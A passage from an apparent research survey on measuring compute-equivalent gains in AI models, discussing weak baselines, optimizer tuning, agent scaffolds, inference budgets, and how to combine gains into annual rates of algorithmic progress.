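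An actual CEG could be further off, because reasoning that the prompt didn't ask for can change the slope of the scaling curve, as uneven elicitation can. In this study, how often models did this didn't track their size, so the slope could be too steep or too shallow. On GSM8K, for example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave long answers to 41% of questions, and the largest Mistral model gave none.

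A firmer instruction doesn't solve the problem. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers a third of the time on GSM8K. Rewording the request changed which model gained more in 13% of model pairs on that benchmark, compared with 1% under the forced baseline.

Changing the baseline can even reverse the sign of an effect. Showing models five example questions with answers but no reasoning lowered GSM8K scores by 5.7 points in the requested baseline and raised them by 2.9 points in the forced one. In the requested baseline, the examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning unasked, which lowered scores more than the examples otherwise raised them.

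Someone who has only forced-baseline gains can estimate requested-baseline gains by multiplying them by the share of requested answers that are short. For Qwen4-Max, the estimate is 3.4 points, close to the measured gain of 2.7. The correction cut the number of misordered pairs on MATH-500 from 84 to 24 out of 406. It worked less well on GSM8K and failed on HotpotQA, where many correct answers are long names.

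The forced baseline is better for a CEG of written reasoning because it keeps that reasoning out of the plain score. However, starting a model's reply can itself change the answer, and at least one model in the study reacted unusually. The requested baseline suits a developer who would otherwise just ask for a short answer. Unprompted reasoning can't explain the low second estimate for chain-of-thought, because Lanham and colleagues read the model's answer from the probabilities it gave to each option, so it had no chance to write out reasoning first.

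The problem is likely to grow. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

### Equal tuning for optimizers

Some of the best evidence on weak baselines comes from research on pre-training. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and AdamW has long been the standard one. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

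Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten rivals on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping any improvement, until no change helped. They then fitted a curve to AdamW's loss to estimate how many times as much text AdamW would need to match a rival's loss. For a model of fixed size, that ratio is a CEG measured on text prediction.

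| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Speed-up with equal tuning | Problem with the original comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | None of note below 0.5 billion parameters | Poorly shuffled data kept AdamW's learning rate low |
| MARS and Cautious | 2 | Below 1.2 on average for optimizers of this type | AdamW baseline similar to Sophia's |
| Muon | 2 | About 1.3 for small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion | Low learning rate for AdamW, and some comparisons before training had finished |
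| SOAP | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 for mid-sized models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion | Little, because its authors had tuned AdamW separately |

The most common fault was setting AdamW's learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, too low. Several papers had copied the rate from the GPT-3 recipe. Raising only this setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, so a claimed twofold speed-up could come entirely from a poorly tuned baseline. Low starting scores similarly inflated the gains in reinforcement-learning papers.

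Giving both optimizers identical settings isn't fair either. Weight decay, which keeps parameters small, works best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing optimizers midway through training is also risky, because their ranking can change as the learning rate falls towards the end.

The estimated speed-up of 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters is uncertain because it depends on a small difference in loss. With the most training text, AdamW finished with a loss of 2.752 and Muon with 2.748. Doubling AdamW's text had lowered its loss by 0.035, so the difference of 0.004 corresponds to about 8% more text. The settings for these runs were extrapolated, and in a check on AdamW, the extrapolation came within 0.003 of the best loss. An error of that size in either run could move the speed-up to about 1.02 or 1.15.

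Poor tuning can also hide a real gain. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that the new optimizers had unsuitable settings at larger sizes. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model. For larger models, they adjusted the learning rate by a rule derived from theory and the weight decay by a rule found through experiments. Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer, Shampoo, then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. This advantage quickly vanished when the researchers left the settings unchanged, and Muon's speed-up at the largest size fell below 1.1 times when they adjusted its settings by a rule that suits AdamW.

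Their suspicion has some support in the records that Wen and colleagues published. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues ran a full search over AdamW's settings for one amount of text, but checked Muon's extrapolated settings only by trying a second learning rate. A speed-up of 1.1 to 1.4 times seems a fair summary for models of this size, but it may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

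Tuning errors matter this much because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can change the estimated compute by 40%. They also found that the most efficient number of tokens per parameter on their data was 9.6 with AdamW and 7.4 with Muon, so the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is only a rough test of whether a model is undertrained.

Even a carefully tuned comparison gives a result for only one setup. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds the optimizer MARS better than Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster than MARS. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the amount of text used for each update to the model. They used batches of at least 0.4 million tokens, while the other study did most of its tuning with batches of 0.1 million or fewer. Researchers who measure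 gains over many years must also choose which older algorithm to use as the reference.

### A checklist for the baseline

An evaluator can check for each mismatch before calculating a CEG. If a mismatch could either raise or lower the estimate, the evaluator should report a range or choose another pair of models.

| Mismatch | How to detect it | Effect on the CEG |
|---|---|---|
| The larger plain model is undertrained | Divide its training tokens by its parameters and compare the result with the best ratio for that data and method | Too high |
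| The smaller model is overtrained | Do the same for the smaller model | Too low |
| The models come from different families | Compare their architecture, training data and release date | Too high if the enhanced model had better data or methods, too low if the plain one did |
| Someone guessed the training compute | Look for a figure from the developer, and recalculate with the lowest and highest plausible values | Wrong by the same factor as the guess |
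| The plain model lacks ordinary fine-tuning | List every step that only the enhanced model received, then test a model that has all of them except the one under study | Too high |
| The plain model already uses the enhancement | Count long answers, read a sample, and repeat the test with forced short answers | Usually too low |
| The plain method is badly tuned | Double and halve its learning rate and other main settings, and see whether it improves | Too high |
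| The new method is badly tuned at larger sizes | Do the same for the new method at the largest size, especially if its gain shrinks as models grow | Too low |
| The comparison uses unfinished training runs | Check whether the learning rate had fallen to its final value in both runs | Either way, though early results often exaggerate the gain |

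## Accounting for tools, scaffolds and inference compute

Some tools and scaffolds let a model do things that no plain model can do, so there is no baseline to compare them with. Other enhancements have a baseline, but they raise the score largely by using far more computation on each answer, which the formula for a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) does not include.

### Tasks that a bare model cannot attempt

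A CEG exists only if plain models reach the enhanced model's score at some level of training compute. On many agent tasks they never do. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built on GPT-4 that searched the web, read the documentation for laboratory hardware, wrote code for a liquid-handling robot and synthesized several chemicals. A model that can only output text would fail at this whether it was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or 10³⁰. Calling the agent's CEG infinite would be misleading, because an agent that succeeded once in a hundred tries would also have an infinite CEG.

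Many benchmarks mix tasks that a bare model could do with tasks that it couldn't, which is harder to spot. Suppose a bare model could answer at most 30% of the questions in a web-research test from memory. More training would raise its score towards 30% but no further. An agent that scored 28% would have a finite CEG, probably a huge one, while an agent that scored 35% would have none. The finite CEG would mostly reflect how much a model has to memorize to make up for not being able to look things up.

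One solution is to use tests on which bare models can compete, such as HumanEval, whose programs are short enough for a model to write without running them. Few domains have such tests. Davidson and colleagues propose a more general solution, which is to compare two scaffolds on the same agent benchmark. An evaluator would run models of several sizes in a simple reference scaffold, fit a scaling curve to their scores, and then test one of the models in the new scaffold. For example, models with 1, 10 and 100 units of training compute might score 5%, 20% and 35% in the reference scaffold. If the new scaffold raised the 10-unit model's score to 35%, the new scaffold's CEG would be 10. METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents came close to this design.

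This CEG no longer measures the value of having tools, because both scaffolds provide them. It therefore can't be used to estimate how much more dangerous a text-only model becomes when it gets access to a computer.

The result also depends on the reference scaffold. If a slightly better reference raised all the plain scores by 10 points, the new scaffold's lead would fall from 15 points to 5 and its CEG from 10 to about 2.

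### Three comparisons of scaffolds

Recent studies disagree about how much the choice of scaffold matters. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found some of the largest differences. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models 139 of these questions, three times each, in three scaffolds:

- **ReAct** is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next.
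- **Planner-actor-rater** divides the work among three roles, which plan the task, carry it out and review progress.
- **Planner-then-executor** makes the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools.

The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions, in percentage points.

| Model | All attempts | Without attempts affected by a software fault |
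|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The fault affected only Anthropic's models, mostly in the two planning scaffolds. The first column counts the affected attempts as wrong, which understates the models' accuracy. The second leaves them out, which may overstate it, because the fault occurred when a model fetched web pages, and the questions where models do this may be harder than average. For Opus, the true difference is probably between 14 and 28 points.

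Even that range doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold's structure, because ReAct had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is cleaner. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86% with planner-then-executor and 75% with planner-actor-rater. On the easier questions, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with either one.

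Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this was true on the easier questions once the faulty attempts were removed, but on the harder questions Opus had the largest difference of all. A scaffold's CEG measured on small models may therefore not apply to the most capable ones.

In *Just a wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed a public leaderboard that records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several agent benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks have both a specialist scaffold and a generalist one, in which the model acts only by writing Python code. In the strongest cases, switching to the specialist scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. For comparison, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year.

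On ScienceAgentBench, the specialist scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate, but on GAIA a specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Model rankings also changed considerably between scaffolds on most of the benchmarks. Scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after accounting for cost and benchmark. This result depends heavily on what the leaderboard contains, because including one poor scaffold greatly increases the variation that scaffolds explain. Gundlach and colleagues stress that many of their results are relative to the generalist scaffold, and that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

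In February 2026, METR found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between its own scaffolds and the ones that AI companies build for programmers. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR compared ReAct with Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5, and its own Triframe scaffold with OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples and Codex in 14.5%. These results don't rule out a moderate difference.

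Differences between the reference scaffolds help reconcile these results. METR compared company products with scaffolds that already worked well, and preliminary tests suggested that it had paired each model with the better of its two scaffolds. The reference in the leaderboard data was a single generalist scaffold that suited some tasks badly. In Starace's study, the reference had different tools, and all the models ran with their reasoning mode off. A scaffold that forces a model to plan may partly replace thinking the model would otherwise do by itself.

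The tasks differed too. Claude Code and Codex are mainly for people who check in on the work, but METR's tasks ran without any human input. The specialist scaffolds on the leaderboard, by contrast, were mostly built for the benchmarks used to test them.

None of the three studies calculated a CEG, and most developers of these models don't publish the training compute needed to calculate one. Still, the studies' results indicate that Claude Code would have a CEG of about 1 relative to ReAct on METR's tasks, and probably a much larger one relative to the generalist scaffold on CORE-Bench Hard, where Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code. Relative to a model with no scaffold, it would often have no CEG at all. A scaffold's CEG therefore means little unless the report names the reference scaffold and its tools.

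### LATS and AlphaCode at equal cost

Scaffolds often use extra computation while a model works on a task. LATS, for example, explores a tree of possible programs, tests them and prompts the model to reflect on failures. On HumanEval it tries up to 5 programs at each of 8 steps, with about two model calls per program. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated that it needed 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times the inference compute of a single answer.

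Their CEG of more than 10 relies on a guess that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. It also relies on a comparison in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), where GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 83.8% and GPT-4 alone scored 80.1%. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *AI Agents That Matter*, when they ran the agents again, five times each, and recorded what they cost.

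| System | Score in the LATS paper | Score in the later test | Cost of all 164 problems in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 46.9% | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 with LDB, a debugging agent | not tested | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 with LATS | 83.8% | 80.4% | $9.49 |
| GPT-4 alone | 80.1% | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4 with up to five tries | not tested | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| GPT-4 with LATS | 92.7% | 88.0% | $134.50 |

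GPT-4 alone now beat GPT-3.5 with LATS by 9 points at about a fifth of the cost, so the lower bound of 10 no longer holds. The same thing happened with the June 2023 versions of the models, where GPT-4 alone scored 86.5% and GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 77.4%. Weak baselines were again a problem, since the models without LATS did much better here than in the LATS paper, probably in part because the later prompts included example tests.

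If GPT-4 had ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, a straight line between the two plain models gives LATS a CEG of 10^(6.5/15.7), or about 2.6. For the June 2023 versions, the CEG is about 1.6. Both figures compare a single answer with a search that cost nearly 200 times as much. The comparison didn't include plain GPT-3.5 with the same budget for repeated tries, but LDB offers a similar test. It reached almost the same score as LATS for a fifteenth of the cost, so the CEG of LATS relative to LDB is about 1.

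Simple retries also did well with GPT-4. The system ran each program on the example tests and tried again if the program failed, with a little more randomness in later tries. Kapoor and colleagues didn't know of any agent paper that had included this baseline on HumanEval. Retrying this way works only because the problems come with tests, so it wouldn't help with tasks whose answers are hard to check.

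AlphaCode, a more extreme case, writes a very large number of programs, discards those that fail the example tests and submits ten of the rest. Davidson and colleagues found that a 300-million-parameter version with a million samples per problem did better than a 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand samples per problem. The larger model used about 100 times as much training compute, so they estimated that the CEG of a thousandfold increase in samples was above 100.

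The larger model can draw more samples too. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), its score rises from 16.9% with a thousand samples to 30.1% with a million. Larger models score higher when all models draw the same number of samples. They also score higher at equal sampling compute once the budget is large enough, although each of their samples takes more compute. At equal budgets, the gain from sampling is 1 by definition, because the extra samples were the only enhancement. For a more sophisticated technique such as LATS, an equal-budget comparison shows whether the method uses the extra compute better than repeated sampling would.

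The figure of 100 is still a correct description of what a small model can do when given enough inference compute. If each program is about 500 tokens long, a million samples from the small model take roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per problem. The larger model took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, so the small model would have to attempt more than 200,000 problems before its extra inference used up the saving in training. The extra inference is therefore negligible for one important problem, but a company that answered millions of questions this way would use much more compute than it saved.

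### Exchanging inference compute for training compute

An evaluator might try to convert the extra inference into training compute and subtract it from the gain. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated the trade-off between the two from released models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Models with a tenth of the training compute therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be about 25 times. He also cites an older rule of thumb of 10 to 100 times the inference compute.

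Under the older rule, using 80 times as much inference compute is equivalent to using between 9 and 80 times as much training compute. Even the original CEG of 10 for LATS would then be near the bottom of the range expected from the extra inference compute alone.

However, the exchange rate between training and inference compute is too unstable for a routine correction. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger had 9 times the training compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about 5 times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Inference compute also stops substituting for training compute once more tokens no longer help. Larger models usually need more computation per token, so a ratio of tokens overstates the ratio of inference compute.

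### Longer thinking in reasoning models

Reasoning training changes both the model and the amount it writes, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from each. Ho and Berg's CEG of around 10 for early reasoning models includes both effects, and they attributed about half of it to longer thinking. Toby Ord argues that longer thinking accounts for a considerably larger share.

Ord uses the same data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its likely base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plots the newer model's score against the number of tokens it generated at different thinking limits, which gives a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. He uses this line to estimate the newer model's score if it had generated as few tokens as the older one. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the benefit of training when output length is held equal, and the rest of the improvement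 comes from generating more tokens.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The disagreement arises mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes longer answers even with extended thinking turned off. Ho and Berg counted the benefit of the extra length as a gain from training, while Ord corrects for it. If the total compute-equivalent gain (CEG) were 10 on each test and every point of improvement multiplied the CEG by the same factor, training would have a CEG of only 1.2 to 2.4 at equal answer length.

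Ord's calculation is a better guide to how much compute the improvement takes each time someone uses the model, but a weaker guide to what caused the improvement, because the training also taught the model to use long answers productively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have gained little from being allowed to write 30 times as much. A fuller comparison would give the base model the same token limit and the best available prompt for long reasoning. Some base models reason well after a suitable opening, as Wang and colleagues found with Olmo, but nobody outside Anthropic can run that test on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained from.

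A straight line can't hold near the ends of the Mock AIME scale, though Ord says longer answers still account for most of the gain with any reasonable S-curve. The data also cover only one pair of models, and the share of the gain from longer answers could have risen or fallen in later models.

### How scores change with the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best recent evidence on larger inference budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks. They let models work for millions of tokens, summarized earlier work when it grew too long, and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. They did five runs per task in which the model learned whether each submission was correct, and five in which it didn't.

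The table shows the average gain over the highest budget that evaluators typically use. The last column converts that gain to a gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because the token increases differed widely.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
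| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's budget rose by only about 40%, which may be why it seems to show almost no gain. All six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, since 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is much less certain because it is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

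These scores are also somewhat generous. A run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Telling the model which answers were wrong mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. A user with a new question usually can't provide such feedback.

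Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently. A small budget can therefore hide part of the progress between generations. For cybersecurity, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models. The upward trend in task length across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

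This is probably because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found this pattern in both its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

There is less evidence that larger budgets reverse rankings. The larger gpt-oss model was ahead at every budget, and the AISI results mostly show newer models extending their lead. Rankings do reverse between AI agents and people. METR's July 2026 note on measuring ability shows agents ahead at low spending and humans ahead at high spending, and METR considers this accurate for most tasks today. The result of such a comparison therefore depends on the budget chosen.

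For a CEG, the budget changes both the enhancement's gain and the slope of the scaling curve. The scores in this table are invented:

| Tokens per task | Plain model | Plain model with 10 times the training | Enhanced model | CEG at equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 30 | 22 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 30 | 45 | 38 | 3.4 |
| 10 million | 32 | 52 | 52 | 10 |

The enhancement helps the model keep making progress on long tasks, so its CEG rises from 1.6 to 10. Someone who compared the enhanced model at 10 million tokens with plain models at 100,000 would credit the enhancement with 32 points. On a curve that rises 10 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that would give a CEG of about 1,600, most of it due to the unequal token budgets.

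### Which figure to report

METR's note lists many ways to summarize a curve of score against spending but gives little guidance on which is best for which purpose. Three of these summaries matter most for a CEG.

**Equal budgets** are the simplest approach. Every model gets the same number of tokens, dollars or FLOP, and the evaluator calculates the CEG from the scores. This works well if scores have stopped rising as the budget grows, but otherwise the result depends on an arbitrary limit.

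**Comparing scores at a plateau** avoids the need to choose a budget limit. The evaluator raises each model's budget until more spending barely improves its score, then compares the final scores. This can be very expensive, and some models never reach a plateau within a budget the evaluator can afford. The method can also make a technique look excellent when its last few points were very expensive to gain.

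**A full curve** shows the score, and if possible the CEG, at several budgets. It is the most informative option and the hardest to misuse, but it requires more test runs or careful records from long ones. METR warns that the early part of a long run isn't quite the same as a short run, because an agent told it has little time may work differently.

A developer choosing a system for a product should use the curve, with cost in dollars, to find the cheapest system that reaches the required score. The CEG adds little to that decision. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollar costs for buyers but not for scientific comparisons, because prices change. In their tests, LATS cost $360 with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and $134.50 with the April 2024 version.

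A forecaster usually wants to separate better methods from greater spending, so it makes sense to compare models at equal inference budgets. The CEG should be estimated at two or more budgets, one of them large, with the same scaffold for every model. The forecaster can then account for growth in inference spending separately. If the CEG already includes the effect of longer thinking, adding that effect to the forecast again would count it twice.

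A safety evaluator needs to know what a model could do for a determined user, so the most relevant score is the one reached with the best available scaffold, at the point where more inference compute no longer raises it. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the evaluator can afford, it is only a lower bound on what the model could do. In a safety evaluation, it would usually be a mistake to discount a gain because it needs expensive inference, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

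Whether the attacker can recognize that success also matters. A hacker can see whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't, so tests of hacking should allow many tries with feedback. Someone following a model's instructions for a slow or costly laboratory procedure gets far fewer chances to find out which answer was right, so a score that gives the model credit if any one of hundreds of answers is correct would greatly overstate what that person could do.

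## Combining estimates and deriving annual rates

Most compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) describe one technique, but forecasters usually want the total effect of several techniques or of a year's progress. Multiplying the separate gains can give a total that is several times too high or too low, and annual rates have further problems.

### When gains multiply

The highest figure in the 2023 survey's summary table is a product. OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in two steps. It first fine-tuned the model on examples of people following instructions, then used reinforcement learning to make its answers score higher with a second model trained on human preferences. In human ratings, the first step helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and the second helped more than a further 130-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two and got a CEG of more than 3,900. (One of their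 footnotes has 4 × 130 = 520 instead, with no explanation.)

Multiplying is legitimate here only under a condition that is easy to miss. Suppose a model has technique A, and adding technique B has a gain of *g*_B. The model with both techniques, trained with compute *C*, then matches a model with A alone trained with *g*_B × *C*. To get from there to a plain model, we need the gain from A at that larger amount of compute:

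combined CEG = *g*_B × (gain from A at compute *g*_B × *C*)

The InstructGPT models ranged from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, a factor of about 130. So the 30-fold gain from fine-tuning would have to hold at 175 billion parameters, and checking this would require a plain GPT-3 about 30 times larger than the largest one. The figure of 3,900 is therefore an extrapolation, although the survey presents it as a lower bound. The survey also reports a direct comparison in which the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 on three ordinary language tests. This supports a combined gain of more than 130 on those tests without multiplying separate estimates.

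Multiplying two gains is harder to justify when researchers measured both against the same plain model, because the two techniques may fix the same weakness. If so, the second adds little once the first is in place. Davidson and colleagues suspected that this happens often, partly because multiplying just a handful of their gains would give an absurdly large total.

### Two tests of multiplication

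In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gains from changes to pre-training, both separately and combined. They ran ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss.

| Modern component | Gain over the older version |
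|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| Normalization before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A simpler form of normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the gains from the individual components gives 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all the components at once, they measured a gain of only 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the Transformer. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a total gain of 21.7, but they measured 7.9.

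These two multiplication errors are mostly the same error. The LSTM comparison includes the same components, and the product is about 2.7 times too high in both cases. The size of the error is also uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while individual training runs gave 2.7, only about a quarter below the predicted 3.55.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy to a Model T engine, which might work much worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributes.

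Multiplying separate gains can overstate or understate the combined gain, depending on how the changes interact and whether each was measured by removal or by addition. Suppose two changes work only in combination and together give a fourfold gain. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so multiplying the ablation results gives 4 × 4 = 16. Adding either one alone to a plain model does nothing, so multiplying those results gives 1 × 1 = 1. If either change alone is enough to give the full fourfold gain, ablations give 1 and separate additions give 16. Most post-training enhancements get their CEG by addition to a plain model, so the ablations don't confirm what Davidson and colleagues suspected about those enhancements, even though the product was too high in this case.

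In another test, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) trained small models with combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data alone gave a gain of 12.0 and better model designs alone gave 3.7, for a product of about 44. Their joint estimate of 1.57 a year compounds to only about 15 over the six years. They nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. These findings can be compatible because effects that add in test-score points multiply in compute only if the scaling curves are straight and parallel.

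### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues' more important result is that a gain can depend heavily on scale, so they define the CEG as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). If the old method needs compute *C* to reach some loss, the new method needs *C* / *f*(*C*). A single CEG is the value of this function at one level of compute.

To find the function for LSTMs and Transformers, they trained models with up to 29 million parameters and fitted

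loss = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent *α* was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The Transformers' loss falls faster as compute grows, so their advantage keeps increasing. The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a lower loss.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023. They split the total gain since 2012 into three parts:

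- 352 from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
- 3.7 from a better split of compute between model size and training text
- 2.6 from everything else, including a factor of 2 taken from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token

The product is about 3,360. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated progress from published models, and Gundlach and colleagues put the total implied by that estimate at 22,000. That is about 6.5 times the product, a gap that better data or untested innovations might fill. The gap could be larger, because the 2024 paper's rate of 2.83 times a year gives 22,000 in less than ten years. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, it would give about 93,000, or about 28 times the product.

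When a gain changes with scale, its size also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. The total describes how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The first two parts of the total, which grow with scale, together come to about 1,300. If the LSTM is instead the model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the same fitted curves imply that a Transformer would need roughly 200 times less compute to match it.

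This extrapolation is fragile because it extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the constant *A* fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is the better guide because keeping *A* fixed also changes the predicted losses at scales where the researchers had measured them.

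The estimates are also uncertain because the researchers ran no experiments on data and relied on literature suggesting that most older web collections are within a factor of 3 of one another. They also found very little research on how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might improve the LSTM and shrink the gain from Transformers, much as equal tuning shrank the claimed advantages of new optimizers. Still, the slopes differ clearly within the measured range, so the gain probably grows with compute, though nobody knows by how much at 10²² FLOP.

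This would make effective compute a misleading quantity, because the usual formula multiplies training compute by one number for the quality of the methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. Better methods help only while *A* is below *T*. Once *A* reaches *T*, further improvements in methods have no effect until training compute increases. A forecaster who used the usual formula in this case would wrongly expect progress to continue after compute stopped growing.

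### The same models with two growth rates

An annual rate needs a reference algorithm, an older method against which each year's models are measured. Gundlach and colleagues show how much depends on this choice with the example of a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise built the same way.

Relative to LSTMs, the CEG of these models grows by about 63% a year, because each model is larger than the last and the Transformer's advantage increases with size. Relative to ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, the CEG stays at 2. Both calculations are correct, but the 63% doesn't measure the pace of new ideas, because nobody in the example invents anything after the first year.

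The performance level can matter as much as the reference. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, which is about a threefold gain per year. At 88% accuracy, near the best performance at the time, it halved every 0.67 months. That would be a gain of about 250,000-fold per year, which can't describe a lasting trend.

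### What the published rates hold fixed

The best-known rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which finds that the compute needed to reach a given text-prediction loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain per year. This rate covers only pre-training, and it mixes better algorithms with better data. The paper also notes that researchers may, over time, have adopted more favorable ways of measuring loss, which would make progress look faster than it was.

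Ho and colleagues later measured capability on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated the effect of compute using the slopes from the three Llama families, subtracted it, and attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods. Their central estimate was a compute-equivalent gain of 6× a year, but the individual families gave 5×, 4× and 20×. The estimate rose to 9× a year when they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models.

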